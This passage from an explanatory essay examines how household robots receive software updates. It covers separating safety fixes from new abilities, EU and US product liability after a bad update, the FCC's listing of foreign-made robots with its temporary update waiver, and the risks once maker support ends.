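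The household paid for a robot that behaved in a certain way and may have arranged its life around that behaviour. The maker can also be wrong about what counts as an improvement, as some Roomba owners found in 2021 when an update sent their vacuums into the furniture. Owners who can refuse an update have some protection against a bad release, and if many refuse, the maker learns that something is wrong.

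### Mandatory fixes and optional abilities

The obvious compromise is to make safety fixes mandatory and new abilities optional. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act partly does this for security updates. From December 2027, automatic security updates must be on by default where they are suitable for the product, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out.

Safety corrections are hard to separate from other changes in a learned policy, because one set of weights controls all of the robot's behaviour. If the maker corrects the dangerous swing by retraining its latest policy, the household also gets the faster table clearing it had refused.

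A maker could support both its newest version and the last one that had a full safety assessment. Households that dislike change would stay on the assessed version, perhaps for a year at a time, and the maker would correct serious faults in both. This costs more than supporting one version, but far less than supporting 50. The maker can also let households choose when to turn on some new abilities. For example, even if the new weights enable a robot to carry a hot drink, its planner can block the task until the household allows it.

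If a household refuses a serious safety fix, its robot should stop doing the dangerous chore but keep doing the others. For example, if the fix concerns table clearing, switching that chore off protects a visiting child as well as the fix would, and the robot can still fold laundry.

The maker decides which updates to call safety fixes, so it could use that label for a change that mainly saves it money. It should therefore have to name the hazard in the notice and give its evidence to the authority. An auditor should check a sample of these claims.

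### Claims in the EU after a bad update

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. In Germany, the new rules will cover apps, other software and AI systems from that day (Nicolas, 2026, in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

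Suppose the family of the burned child in Lyon bought their robot in January 2027 and the faster policy arrived in March. They have to prove the burn, the defect and the link between them. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. A robot that still receives its maker's updates therefore remains within the maker's control after it is sold.

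The recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, help the family in several ways:

- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. If the maker doesn't comply, the court should presume that the robot was defective. The family would want the new policy's results in tests with people seated at the table.
- A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital does not mention software versions, but a shared policy seems a strong reason to apply the same logic.
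- A warning does not make a defective product safe, and the maker must expect children to behave like children. A notice about the faster arm informs the family without shifting the blame to them.

The maker has some protection too. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so the maker can describe a fix honestly without fearing that the notice alone will decide a lawsuit. It can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the robot was under the maker's control, though member states can restrict this defence. The defence may not cover a rare fault that the maker's tests missed, because the fleet's records could have revealed it.

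A robot sold before the deadline may come under the new rules later if an update substantially modifies it. Under the recitals, the modified product counts as newly placed on the market when the update takes effect, and the test for "substantial" comes from product safety law. For a robot that counts as machinery, whether an update is substantial could therefore depend on whether it made a new guard necessary. If product safety law has no test, a change in the robot's risk profile is enough.

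Under the directive, anyone who is hurt can claim, including guests and carers, and a contract cannot limit this liability. EngineAI caps its total liability at the price of the product, but mandatory law overrides its agreement. People can also claim for damage to other property, such as a broken glass table, and for lost data, although a family that can restore its data at no cost may have no financial loss to claim. If a robot only becomes worse at folding shirts, the sales contract applies instead, because the directive covers safety.

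### Missing and refused updates

Under the directive, a maker that could have sent an update needed to keep a robot safe, but didn't, cannot defend itself by arguing that the robot was safe when sold. This applies even though the directive does not oblige makers to supply updates. Suppose an attacker discovers in 2028 that a printed pattern makes the gripper open. If the maker never sends a correction and the robot drops a pan on someone, the maker may have to pay compensation.

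If the maker sends a correction and the owner does not install it, the recitals treat the update as outside the maker's control, and a court can reduce an injured owner's compensation for the owner's own negligence. If the policy was already defective when the maker supplied it, the owner's refusal should not reduce what an injured guest receives from the maker. If the robot became unsafe only because it lacked the later correction, the guest may have to claim against the owner instead. Notices about safety fixes should explain this, since few people would expect that declining one could make them liable to a guest.

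### Claims in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. Courts traditionally ask whether a product was defective when it left the maker, a test that is hard to apply when an update introduced the fault two years later. The injured person can argue that the update was itself a defective product, that the maker tested it carelessly, or, in many states, that the maker failed to warn of a danger it discovered after the sale. Courts have not settled whether software alone is a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead. The family in Ohio could therefore have a good case, but the rules are less certain for them than for the family in Lyon.

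### Foreign-made robots and the end of support

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises equipment that emits radio signals, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses a national security risk. New models of listed equipment cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. Under the FCC's public notice (2026), a robot is exempt only if the Department of War determines that it does not pose such risks.

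The definition covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including any docking station, and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* notes that the software includes machine-learning weights and that household robots can qualify. FOX 4's *Robotic vacuums swept up in new US crackdown over national security risks* (2026) reports that the FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums qualify. A stationary laundry-folding machine should fall outside the definition.

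To count as domestic, a robot must be assembled in the United States, and American components must exceed 65% of its total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). A humanoid built in California from imported motors could therefore count as foreign-produced.

Owners may keep using robots they have already bought, and shops may keep selling models that the FCC authorised before the listing, according to its fact sheet (2026). A 2025 rule bars makers from modifying listed equipment, even if the FCC authorised it earlier, and would have blocked security patches too. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued on the same day as the listing, suspends the rule for these robots, so they may receive software updates that "mitigate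 harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029.

The waiver explicitly covers updates that keep a robot working, such as security patches and changes for compatibility with other operating systems. A policy that stops the arm from swinging at faces should also qualify, because it reduces harm. It is unclear whether a new ability, such as carrying hot drinks, qualifies. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* warns that software changes outside this waiver need a separate one. The FCC may have imposed a version of the compromise between fixes and abilities, without addressing the problem that one set of weights can contain both.

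Nobody knows whether updates will be permitted after that date. The FCC's first update waiver for foreign drones ran until 1 January 2027, and in May 2026 the agency extended it to 2029, so another extension is plausible. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reported in late October that permanent rules for already authorised equipment were still pending. Someone who buys a listed robot in December 2026 can count on updates being permitted for about two years, but the maker may stop sending them sooner.

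From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to tell EU buyers at the time of purchase when security updates will end, and normally to provide them for at least five years. US law sets no similar minimum for home robots. When the start-up Embodied ran out of money in late 2024, it told families that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would stop working because the robot depended on the company's servers.

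A table-clearing robot that keeps working after its maker ends support could be more dangerous than one that stops, because nobody would correct a fault discovered later. Before support ends, the maker should install the last fully assessed policy and ensure that the stop button and safety limits work without its servers. It should also give the household a switch for each chore. If someone discovers in 2030 that the old policy drops hot pans, the household could turn off chores that involve them without an update.
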